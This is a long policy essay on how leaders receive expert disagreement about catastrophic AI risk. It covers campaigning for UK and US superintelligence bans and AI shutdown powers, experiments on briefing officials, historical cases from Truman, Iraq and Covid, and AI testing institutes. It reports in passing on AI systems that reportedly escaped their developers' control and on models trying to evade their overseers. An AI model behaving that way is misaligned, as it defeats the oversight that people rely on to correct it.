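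ControlAI almost certainly caused most of these signatures, if only by asking, because politicians rarely sign a statement unless someone shows it to them. When it started, only one sitting legislator in the world had signed a statement on extinction from AI. It isn't clear whether the 45 minutes of explanation influenced politicians or whether the request at the end would have been enough.

### From signatures to legislation

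Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, says in a post that the organisation's work also led to two debates in the House of Lords (Andrea, 2026). In the first, on 8 January 2026, a peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the second, on 29 January, a peer recalled that a committee had proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days (Westminster Brief). The comparison shows people who think it is too early to legislate that a government can set a limit before the technology reaches it.

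The MP who opened a Commons debate on AI in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI, a separate campaign group, for helping to prepare it, according to Parallel Parliament (2025).

Ministers' answers barely changed. In November 2025 the government said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and that Britain already regulated AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). On 26 January it told the Lords that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether anyone could build it, and it pointed to the AI Security Institute's work (Westminster Brief).

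On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, tabled amendment NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped to draft it, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. NC12 would have let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in an emergency. Part of the definition of an emergency, given in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), is that the minister must reasonably believe that an AI system used in a data centre has helped to compromise an important computer network, whether or not the system acted autonomously. There would also have to be a reasonable likelihood of large-scale harm to life, infrastructure or national security.

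Sobel explained the safeguards in the Commons on 16 June (Hansard, 2026). Operators would install the means to shut down quickly and hold regular drills. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of using the power, and an operator could go to the High Court at once. Sobel did not oppose the build-out, but in effect he asked for backing to be conditional on these safeguards. He said that having data centres in Britain was useful because the government could regulate them.

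He then chose not to push NC12 to a vote. MPs voted on three other amendments that day and rejected them all, the closest by 162 votes to 246. The bill then passed its third reading without a division (Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). Backbenchers often withdraw an amendment they expect to lose and ask for a meeting instead, as Sobel did. But a vote would have shown how many of the MPs who signed ControlAI's statement would defy their party to support NC12, which would be much better evidence of changed minds than their signatures.

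The minister replied that the bill already contained a suitable power. If a threat to a regulated organisation's network endangered national security, the government could order the organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it. That covers part of what Sobel wanted, but he also wanted operators to prepare for a shutdown, since an order is of little use if nobody can carry it out quickly.

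In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tried again in the Lords with a similar amendment. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is a good objection to relying on a British switch to prevent human extinction. It is weaker if the dangerous system is running in a British data centre and attacking British hospitals or power stations, because turning off the data centre would remove at least some of the system's compute.

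Sobel had meanwhile presented a more ambitious proposal on 8 September, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it would ban AI systems able to seriously damage Britain's security by getting round or disabling the human authorities, create criminal offences, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Nobody can safely test for that ability by building the system first, so the bill would also monitor and restrict "precursors". Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes these as resources or inputs that developers could use to build superintelligence. Large amounts of compute would presumably qualify, in which case the bill could affect the build-out much more than NC12.

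Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government refused to support it that same day, though it was "exploring" narrower measures. A week later, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to reconsider, and the government said a ban was not the right approach. Parliament had listed the bill's second reading for 13 November. Backbenchers' bills seldom become law without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to get much further. The steps that Burnham's office announced after the AI Security Institute's letter did not include a ban.

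One of Sobel's requests matches something the government later did. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel urged ministers to make AI safety part of Britain's G20 presidency, and in November Burnham announced a safety agreement for the G20 summit. Britain was going to chair the G20 anyway, so officials could easily have had the idea without Sobel.

### Hinton's briefing to Congress

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development on 3 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton briefed members of the US Congress in mid-September, and Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September. Because they had announced it before the briefing, the briefing doesn't explain their decision to propose it.

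Sanders's office instead justified the bill by saying that AI systems had escaped their developers' control over the summer. In August, Casar had already led dozens of lawmakers in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic. On the day he and Sanders announced their bill, a Democrat and a Republican introduced a separate bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'* reports.

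In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti says that ControlAI had shared its own draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. Sanders and Casar did not simply adopt that draft, which would ban superintelligence but let other AI development continue, because they want a wider pause. Most of ControlAI's American briefings have been for staff. By the spring, it had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices.

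The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Congress that had done little about AI. Better evidence of Hinton's influence would be a member of Congress who opposed regulation before hearing him and voted for it afterwards.

### Experiments with officials

In a randomised experiment, people are chosen at random to receive information, so any later difference between them and those who didn't receive it probably comes from the information. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of studies of government programmes, valued larger studies more highly, and revised their beliefs after seeing the results.

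The other experiment measured what mayors did. Researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and later checked which municipalities were sending such letters. Informing mayors made them 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the policy. So a short briefing can change what a government does, although this one didn't change most mayors' decisions.

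In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) asked policymakers, practitioners and researchers at development-bank workshops how well a programme would work, showed them results, and asked again. Participants changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad news. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was, so an imprecise estimate could influence them almost as much as a precise one.

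Toma and Bell (2024), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US government policymakers to value programmes that differed in how much good they did. The valuations rose much less than the benefits. For example, a policymaker might pay only slightly more for a programme that helps 10,000 people than for one that helps 1,000. Policymakers became more sensitive to impact when they saw two programmes side by side, or when the total cost was restated as a yearly cost per person affected.

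### What could carry over to AI

The result from Brazil should apply best to small, specific requests. Sending reminder letters is cheap, a mayor can order it alone, and researchers had measured whether it works. Requiring data-centre operators to report incidents is somewhat similar, but refusing a build-out is expensive, powerful companies oppose it, and its value depends on what other countries do. When a parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", she began bringing up practical steps earlier in her meetings.

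The mayors also had a record of the policy being tried many times. No briefing on AI catastrophe can offer that, because there is no large set of countries that lost control of AI to compare with the rest. Officials who prefer large studies might therefore discount the whole subject, or mistake a survey of 1,580 researchers' opinions for a large study of the danger itself.

The tendency to neglect uncertainty probably carries over to AI, where it could matter more. A leader might trust the researchers' median estimate of 10% as much as a measured tax result. The preference for good news might also carry over, in which case a prime minister who heard both a growth forecast and a warning would be moved more by the forecast. That comparison is looser, though, because "bad news" in the workshops meant that a programme worked less well than hoped, not that it might kill people. Fear could well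 lead politicians to give the warning more weight.

Insensitivity to scale would be a serious problem in a decision like the one in the worked example, where the safety conditions were worthwhile at the high estimate of the risk but not at the low one. An official who feels much the same about both estimates will make the wrong decision under one of them. Comparing the conditions with another safety measure of similar cost, such as stockpiling vaccines, might help. Restating the cost per person protected would not settle the matter, because experts disagree about how many people the conditions could be expected to save.

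### An experiment on AI briefings

A direct test could include only politicians who have already agreed to a meeting, so that differences between those who accept and those who decline don't skew the results. The organisers would randomise the order of the meetings and compare the views of politicians who have been briefed with those of politicians still waiting. Everyone would eventually get a briefing, so a campaign or a parliamentary research service could run the test at almost no extra cost.

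The politicians who meet first could receive one of two briefings of equal length. One would give the warning as ControlAI does, and the other would give the range of expert views, with the best argument on each side. Three months later, before the remaining politicians had their meetings, an independent interviewer would test how well both groups could describe the experts' disagreement. To measure action, the researchers could record which politicians co-sponsor or vote for a safety condition on data centres.

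The difficulty is recruiting enough politicians. The table gives the total number needed, split into two equal groups, for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The calculation assumes that 30% of unbriefed politicians would support such a condition.

| Support among briefed politicians | Effect of the briefing | Politicians needed |
|---|---|---|
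| 40% | 10 points | About 710 |
| 50% | 20 points | About 180 |
| 60% | 30 points | About 80 |

To detect an effect as large as that of the briefing for Brazilian mayors, the experiment would need more politicians than the 650 in the House of Commons. Even with a comparison group, a study of ControlAI's 126 direct briefings could reliably have detected only an effect of about 25 points or more. Comparing two kinds of briefing with a waiting group would require even more people. Researchers could recruit from several legislatures, or from the thousands of local councillors who vote on planning applications for data centres. Spreading the sample out would also make politicians less likely to pass on what they heard to colleagues who are still waiting. Such sharing would make a briefing look less effective than it was.

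Researchers cannot run a randomised experiment on a single prime minister, but they could randomise the papers given to the officials who write a prime minister's briefing notes, and then count how many of the notes mention the experts' disagreement.

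## Earlier decisions made while experts disagreed

Few outsiders have seen the papers that went to Trump or Burnham, but historians and inquiries have seen those given to some earlier leaders. Harry Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950 against the advice of his government's leading scientific committee on atomic weapons. George W. Bush invaded Iraq in 2003 after two of his own agencies had disputed a main piece of evidence for an Iraqi nuclear programme. In March 2020 Boris Johnson received consensus advice on Covid-19 from a committee of scientists, while other scientists called for faster action. The three leaders received very different accounts of these disagreements.

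### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists proposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran nuclear weapons work, asked its advisory committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, for advice on the proposal. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October.

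The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of working within five years. It saw no limit to the bomb's power except the difficulty of delivering it. All eight members opposed an all-out effort at that time, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the bomb, and wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light", and wanted instead to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

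Truman received this advice almost intact. In November the AEC's five commissioners sent him a memorandum, later printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, with the committee's views attached. They told him what each of them recommended. David Lilienthal, the chairman, and two colleagues opposed building the bomb at that time. The other two wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about arms control first, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. The commissioners also listed facts that counted against the majority, such as the likelihood that the Soviets could build a Super about as quickly. Their one-sentence summary of Fermi and Rabi's view mentioned the pledge but left out the moral objection, which appeared only in the attachment.

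In January 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, wrote a rebuttal of the scientists. They argued that the bomb might deter a war and that it was folly to call one weapon more immoral than another. *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes how Lilienthal asked to show the rebuttal to Oppenheimer's committee. He was refused because Truman regarded it as "confidential advice to the President". The scientists therefore couldn't answer the Chiefs, who had read their arguments. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that Truman thought the Chiefs' paper "made a lot of sense".

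A reply might have helped him, because the two sides disagreed about whether the Super was worth its cost. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys 100 times the area. Lee DuBridge, a member of the committee, thought that 30 atomic bombs could replace one Super against any realistic target, and that the material and reactor time needed for one Super could produce eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super was only two to three times cheaper for each square mile destroyed. The Pentagon was best placed to check such estimates, but two of the AEC's representatives noted that the military had full access to the AEC's technical information and gave it almost no military estimates in return.

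Truman had asked Lilienthal, the defence secretary Louis Johnson and the secretary of state Dean Acheson for a recommendation. Acheson's staff proposed finding out whether the bomb would work, but postponing any decision to produce it until after a full review of national policy. When the three men met on the morning of 31 January, Acheson read out only the conclusions of the staff paper, to save time. Johnson asked him to delete the postponement, and he agreed. They then went straight to the White House for a meeting with Truman that lasted seven minutes, according to Galison and Bernstein. When Lilienthal began to explain his objections, Truman interrupted to say that there was now so much public excitement that he had no choice.

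Truman had the scientists' case for more than two months before he decided, though he sounds like a leader who didn't listen. Lilienthal told Acheson that if the AEC had supported the bomb in November, nobody would have considered the fundamental issues. Galison and Bernstein call the decision "virtually inevitable", given Truman's own inclinations, the pressure from Congress and the public, and his trust in Acheson. A fairer exchange of papers would have informed Truman better but probably wouldn't have changed his decision.

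The public knew much less. Truman announced only that the AEC would "continue its work" on atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). In March, according to The New York Review of Books, he secretly ordered the all-out effort that all eight scientists had opposed. By then the AEC had learned that Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at its Los Alamos laboratory, was a Soviet spy. Truman had forbidden officials to release more information without his approval, and the committee's report stayed secret until 1974.

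Oppenheimer's advice against the hydrogen bomb counted against him at a security hearing in 1954. A questioner made him confirm that he had signed the words "a super bomb should never be produced", as Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reported, and the AEC withdrew his clearance. Hewlett and Duncan think that advisers who objected on moral and political grounds lost the protection that technical advisers normally have. Scientists who saw this had good reason to keep their later advice narrow.

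After the report became public, York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, judged the committee's opposition basically correct. The committee's forecasts had mixed accuracy. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, well within the five years. The majority had thought it far from certain that the Soviets would have one within a decade, but the Soviets tested a thermonuclear weapon in 1953 and a much more powerful design in 1955. Soviet scientists had begun work before Truman decided, which weakens the hope that American restraint would have set an example but doesn't refute the committee's claim that a large stock of atomic bombs would have been enough for retaliation.

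Truman's advisers argued about whether the United States should have the hydrogen bomb, but they agreed on what it would do if it worked. AI researchers disagree about whether the catastrophe would happen at all, so a leader has to judge the danger as well as the policy. Truman also kept the decision on whether to use the bomb. A prime minister who approves a data centre has no such later decision over the systems that run there, particularly if the danger is that people lose control of them. Another difference is that no private American company would have built the hydrogen bomb if Truman had refused.

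### The Iraq intelligence estimate

In the autumn of 2002, American intelligence agencies wrote a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons, called a National Intelligence Estimate, in about three weeks, although estimates normally take months. They judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade, according to the *Case Study* of Iraq by the US WMD Commission, a later official inquiry.

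Part of their evidence was that Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) and the Energy Department's intelligence office thought they were more likely for conventional weapons. The Energy Department still accepted, on other evidence, that Iraq had restarted its programme, but INR did not find the case for a full programme compelling.

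Different readers received different accounts of this disagreement:

| Version | Reader | Treatment of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Full estimate, 1 October 2002 | Officials and members of Congress with clearance | Names the dissenting agencies, gives their views and includes confidence levels |
| President's Summary, early October 2002 | Bush | Says that INR and the Energy Department thought the tubes were more likely for conventional weapons |
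| Unclassified version, 4 October 2002 | The public | Mostly refers to "most analysts" without naming the dissenters; no confidence levels |
| Declassified extracts, 18 July 2003 | The public, four months after the invasion | Include INR's dissent |

The dissent about the tubes reached Bush in a one-page summary delivered in early October, according to *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006). Mother Jones quotes the summary's statement that the two agencies "believe that the tubes more likely are intended for conventional weapons". Three months later, in his State of the Union speech, Bush presented the tubes as evidence of a nuclear weapons programme and didn't mention the disagreement.

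Still, one sentence gave Bush little basis for judging the dispute. He would have learned from it who disagreed, but not why. Nor would he have learned that the Energy Department, which was in the minority, had the most relevant expertise because it employed the government's centrifuge specialists. A clear majority of agencies favored the centrifuge explanation, but the dispute looks much closer when their expertise is considered. The longer text explained the dissents, but White House officials told reporters in July 2003 that Bush had not read all of it.

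The unclassified version gave the public far less information. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that it did not mention the dissents of the Energy Department, the Air Force or INR on the subjects they disputed. It used phrases such as "most analysts assess" for judgements that entire agencies had rejected, and gave a reason for a disagreement only once. It also left out a box showing how confident the agencies were in each judgement. It stated that all intelligence experts agreed that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons, which is true only if INR's finding of a limited effort counts as agreement.

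Readers can miss the dissent even when it is in front of them. The White House released extracts from the estimate in July 2003, according to the National Security Archive's *What the President Leaked* (2006). Peter King, a Republican congressman, put the text, including the dissent, in the Congressional Record. King (2003) still introduced it as a clear statement of the agencies' "consensus view" that Saddam Hussein was trying to rebuild his nuclear capacity.

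American inspectors later found no active nuclear programme and concluded that the tubes were for rockets. INR and the Energy Department had been right about the tubes. But most of the agencies, including INR, had believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the inspectors found no stockpiles of those either. Because there had been little dissent about those weapons, an adviser who reported every dissent to Bush would still have given him a badly wrong picture of them.

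Bush had seen the doubt about the tubes but gave the public a firmer version, much as Burnham's press notice left out the AI Security Institute's qualification. The Iraq dissenters thought the danger smaller than the majority did, so officials who left out their views exaggerated it. A summary of AI risk, however, can understate or exaggerate the danger, depending on whether it leaves out the highest or the lowest estimates. Inspectors could also settle the Iraq question by searching the country, but no search can show whether a future AI system will escape control.

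### Britain's agreed advice on Covid-19

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised British ministers during the pandemic. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired it with Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. Several teams modelled the epidemic and agreed a joint statement, which SAGE discussed before Vallance and Whitty took the conclusions to Johnson and other ministers. Ministers therefore usually heard the agreed position rather than the argument behind it.

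On 13 March 2020 SAGE unanimously agreed, according to its minutes, that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. The next day more than 200 scientists, most of them from other fields, published an open letter demanding stronger measures immediately. SAGE advised stricter social distancing on 16 March, and Johnson announced a lockdown on 23 March.

SAGE had agreed on a forecast, but a minister could easily have read it as unanimous advice against suppression. The forecast did not settle whether suppressing the first peak would still be worthwhile to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed and to gain time for testing, treatments and vaccines. Britain suppressed the first wave and later had a second.

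SAGE's minutes did not attribute opinions to individuals, so it is hard to tell from them whether the committee smoothed over a disagreement or never had one. The government released neither the minutes nor a list of members until May 2020. If the members really did agree on 13 March, the problem was who attended, and recording dissent would not have helped.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, covered preparation in the years before the pandemic, not SAGE's meetings in March 2020. It found that ministers had not heard a broad enough range of scientific opinion, that advisers had too little freedom to express differing views, and that groupthink had often undermined the advice. It recommended using "red teams" of outsiders to challenge plans. Two House of Commons committees had already found groupthink in the early response too, concluding in October 2021 that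 the slow start was a deliberate policy that official scientific advisers had proposed.

In its second report, in November 2025, the inquiry described the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late". It estimated that a lockdown a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. SAGE's habit of giving agreed advice explains at most part of that delay, because poor data had also hidden how far the virus had spread, and ministers chose when to act.

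Consensus advice is also useful, because a prime minister with an hour to spare can't settle a dispute between epidemiologists, and someone has to reconcile their models. From May 2020 the government published its estimate of the virus's reproduction number as a range drawn from several models, which gave ministers and the public some idea of the uncertainty without requiring them to understand any one model. A range is less useful when experts disagree about how the world works, because a prime minister who sees only the range may not know there are opposing arguments to hear.

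Covid infections doubled every few days, and hospital figures soon showed whether a forecast was wrong, so SAGE could change its advice within a weekend. There may be no comparable figures for AI risk. Incidents such as the Hugging Face breach are few, and experts disagree about what they imply. If experts agreed on a view about loss of control that was too reassuring, a catastrophe could be the first clear evidence that they were wrong.

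### Who holds the evidence

In all three cases, public bodies held most of the evidence. The American government owned the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and had its own intelligence on Iraq. Britain's health service and public health agencies collected the figures on infections and deaths. Departments still withheld information from one another, as the Pentagon did from the AEC, but a president or prime minister could have ordered them to share it.

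Private companies own most of the evidence on frontier AI, including the models, their training records and their activity logs. Governments and independent researchers mostly see what the companies choose to show them, as with the outside review of the Hugging Face breach.

This makes disagreement harder for a leader to interpret. INR and the other agencies argued about the same tubes, whereas two AI experts may disagree because one has seen a company's internal tests, under a contract that forbids describing them, and the other hasn't. A prime minister who hears both can't easily tell whether they differ in judgement or in information, and may weigh the two views equally even when one rests on much better evidence.

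Company staff also can't dissent the way INR could. The agencies that write a National Intelligence Estimate can put their objections in the text, under their own names. A researcher who thinks a company is playing down safety test results has no right to include an objection in what the company tells the government. The researcher can resign and warn the public, as Jacob Coxon did, but the company keeps the evidence.

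Leaders today have one advantage over Truman, who kept most of the argument about the atomic bomb out of public view. AI researchers argue in public, so a prime minister can read both sides without anyone's permission. But the public debate lacks evidence that might settle some of the argument, such as how often unreleased models try to evade their overseers.

Later investigators may also be unable to find out what AI companies knew when leaders backed their projects. Historians could reconstruct Truman's decision because his government kept the papers and eventually made them public. AI companies have no general duty to give their records to a public archive. A British public inquiry can compel people in Britain to produce documents, but it would have much less power over a company that keeps its records in California. It could obtain every note a prime minister received about a data centre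 and still not learn what the company's own tests had found by then.

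## Institutions that bring expert views to leaders

Truman, Bush and Johnson each had standing bodies to gather expert opinion for them. Leaders who approve AI infrastructure have several such bodies, some decades old and some created for AI since 2023. What a leader learns from each depends on who picks the experts, who receives their advice, whether it reports disagreement among them, whether it arrives before the government commits land or money, and whether anyone has to reply to it.

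| Mechanism | Who chooses the experts | Who receives the advice | Does it show dissent? | Does it come before investment decisions? | Must anyone reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Government appoints the directors, who hire staff | Ministers and developers; the public sees part | Seldom; it gives one institutional view | No rule requires it | No |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Commerce Department, with White House intervention | Commerce Department and White House | Model assessments secret since June 2026 | No rule requires it | No |
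| Chief scientific adviser (UK) | Civil service and prime minister | Prime minister and Cabinet, mostly in private | Depends on the adviser | When ministers ask | Ministers should explain a departure from scientific advice |
| President's science council (US) | The president | The president | Depends on the council | AI risk study began in October 2026 | No |
| National Risk Register (UK) | Officials | Departments, emergency planners, the public | No | It has its own timetable | No |
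| Intelligence assessments | The agencies | Leaders and cleared officials | Named dissents in US estimates; usually an agreed text in Britain | When leaders ask | No |
| Politburo study sessions (China) | Party leadership | China's most senior officials | Not in published accounts | AI sessions followed the main national plan | No |
| Select committee inquiries (UK) | MPs | Parliament, then government | Yes, witnesses contradict one another in public | Sometimes | Government normally replies to a report within two months |
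| Technology-assessment offices | Their staff | Legislators | Usually, as competing arguments or options | Sometimes | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Its chair, with advisers whom governments nominate | Governments and the public | Yes, in words | The January 2025 edition came 16 days after Britain's plan | No |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Secretary-general proposes, General Assembly appoints | 193 governments and the public | It leaves out findings without broad consensus | First report in July 2026 | No |

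No rule requires a minister to use any of these mechanisms before approving a data centre.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of Rishi Sunak's meeting with three AI company heads in May 2023. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". Developers usually give AISI a model before releasing it, and its staff look for dangerous abilities and ways round the safeguards. They tell the developer what to fix and report their findings to the government. Transformer noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that AISI had discovered, and none that its American counterpart had.

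Published comparisons imply different budgets for AISI. Associated Press puts the American centre's $10m a year at about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies roughly $80m. Transformer puts the ratio at almost six to one, which implies a little under $60m. They may be using different years or counting different costs. According to Westminster Brief, a minister described to the House of Lords in June 2026 £1.6bn for Britain's own AI capabilities, made up of £500m for British AI companies and £1.1bn for a plan on AI hardware. Even the higher estimate of AISI's budget is small by comparison, though the £1.6bn probably covers several years.

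AISI's main weakness is that it has no legal right to test anything. The same minister said AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. Eleven weeks later Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic restricted the model to approved partners, so AISI couldn't buy access as it could with a public product.

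Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told the Commons Business and Trade Committee that nobody outside the United States had been given the model, which suggests Anthropic had not singled out AISI. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back other models. According to ITPro, a senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies". If that policy lasts, AISI will often have to base its advice to a prime minister about the newest systems on older models and whatever information Washington or the companies pass on.

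A law could require developers to let AISI test any frontier model they sell in Britain. Developers might respond by releasing models in Britain later, or not at all. They also voluntarily tell AISI things that a law might not require them to disclose, and de Zoete describes daily conversations with them. The voluntary system produced good evidence while the companies and the American government were willing to cooperate, but a prime minister can't rely on access that either can withdraw within a week.

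Members of Parliament have had trouble reaching AISI too. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, called the evidence central to his committee's inquiry into AI and the workforce. The committee had already held its final hearing with ministers on 8 July, before its members could talk to the institute's scientists (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

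Ministers refer MPs to AISI for answers. In February 2026 an MP asked how good the current methods of modelling frontier AI risk were. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government had established AISI to deepen its understanding of those risks, according to Parallel Parliament. He did not say what AISI had found.

### The American testing centre

AISI's US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026. CAISSI tests frontier models and, in Transformer's view, has some of the best technical staff in Washington, but no official or company is legally required to listen to them.

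The export controls that took Anthropic's models offline in June were a good test of the centre's influence. Its director was briefed on what the models could do, and his staff seem to have tested them a few days before the decision. But Transformer concluded that the tests had little effect, because the outcome depended on a contest between people close to Donald Trump, including David Sacks, Scott Bessent and several business leaders.

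The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST now also runs the centre. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. In August members of Congress asked why, and the centre still wasn't publishing research in November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

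Money is the easiest of these problems to fix. The $10m is about half of one per cent of the $1.85bn that Congress gave NIST, according to figures in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of the House of Representatives. A bipartisan bill would provide $20m a year, though its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100m. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Obernolte the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", because people who can test models earn far more in industry. The administration's request for 2027 would raise spending from $11m to $28m. NIST's *budget updates and discussion* (2026) gives the purpose as faster innovation, wider adoption of American AI abroad and dominance over foreign competitors.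 A larger budget might therefore pay for more testing or for more promotion of American AI.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports a White House official as saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre closer to decisions. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November staff were informally reporting to a White House office.

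Critics fear that political staff could now soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Supporters answer that the findings might at last reach Trump, which is a fair point after what happened in June. Closeness to the leader isn't unusual, since AISI's chief technology officer also advised Keir Starmer. But AISI publishes much of its work, so outsiders could often notice if a British minister misdescribed a finding. Because CAISSI's assessments are secret, nobody outside government could tell whether Trump had received an accurate version.

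Its findings may also have to compete with those of Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News, but has no legal authority, according to Stan. Its charter treats industry as the main vehicle for managing AI risks, officials told the Wall Street Journal, according to Hindustan Times. Clayton said when he took the job that "the risk of not being first is high". He may be right, but the force is supposed to advise on the government's responsibilities, and it started with part of that question already decided.

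### Science advisers, risk registers and intelligence

Britain has had a government chief scientific adviser since 1964. The adviser can speak directly to the prime minister and runs the Government Office for Science, which in October 2023 published a paper on the future risks of frontier AI with five scenarios for 2030. Most departments also have a chief scientific adviser. In 2010, after dismissing a drugs adviser for disagreeing in public, the government adopted principles under which ministers should publicly explain why a policy departs from scientific advice. This helps only when the advice is public, and most of a chief scientific adviser's advice to a prime minister is private.

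American presidents choose their science advisers more freely. Kratsios runs the White House science office, whose budget has stayed at $8m a year, less than CAISSI's (House Science Committee, 2026). According to The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), Trump also created the current version of that council by executive order and appointed its first members. A president is more likely to listen to advisers he has picked, but they are less likely to tell him he is wrong.

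Risk registers should be the natural place for an unlikely but enormous danger. Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment in which officials imagine a reasonable worst case for each risk and score its likelihood and impact from one to five. The 2023 edition mentioned AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem, but did not score its likelihood or impact.

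If officials had scored an AI catastrophe on the register's scales, a single likelihood score would have hidden a disagreement between forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.3%, which falls in the register's 0.2% to 1% band, while its superforecasters put it at 0.1%, which falls in the lowest band. The scale for deaths is a bigger problem, because its top level starts just above 1,000, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people and one that killed 800 million would both score five. The register also covers at most about the next five years, whereas the experts' estimate rises to 2% by 2050. It suits planners who need to know how many hospital beds to prepare, but a prime minister couldn't use it to weigh the benefits of a data centre against the risk of catastrophe.

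British intelligence analysts express uncertainty more precisely. They use a probability scale on which a "remote chance" means up to about 5% and "likely" means 55–75%, and they state their confidence separately. If AISI had used such a scale in its November letter, Andy Burnham could have learned roughly how probable AISI thought its conclusion was.

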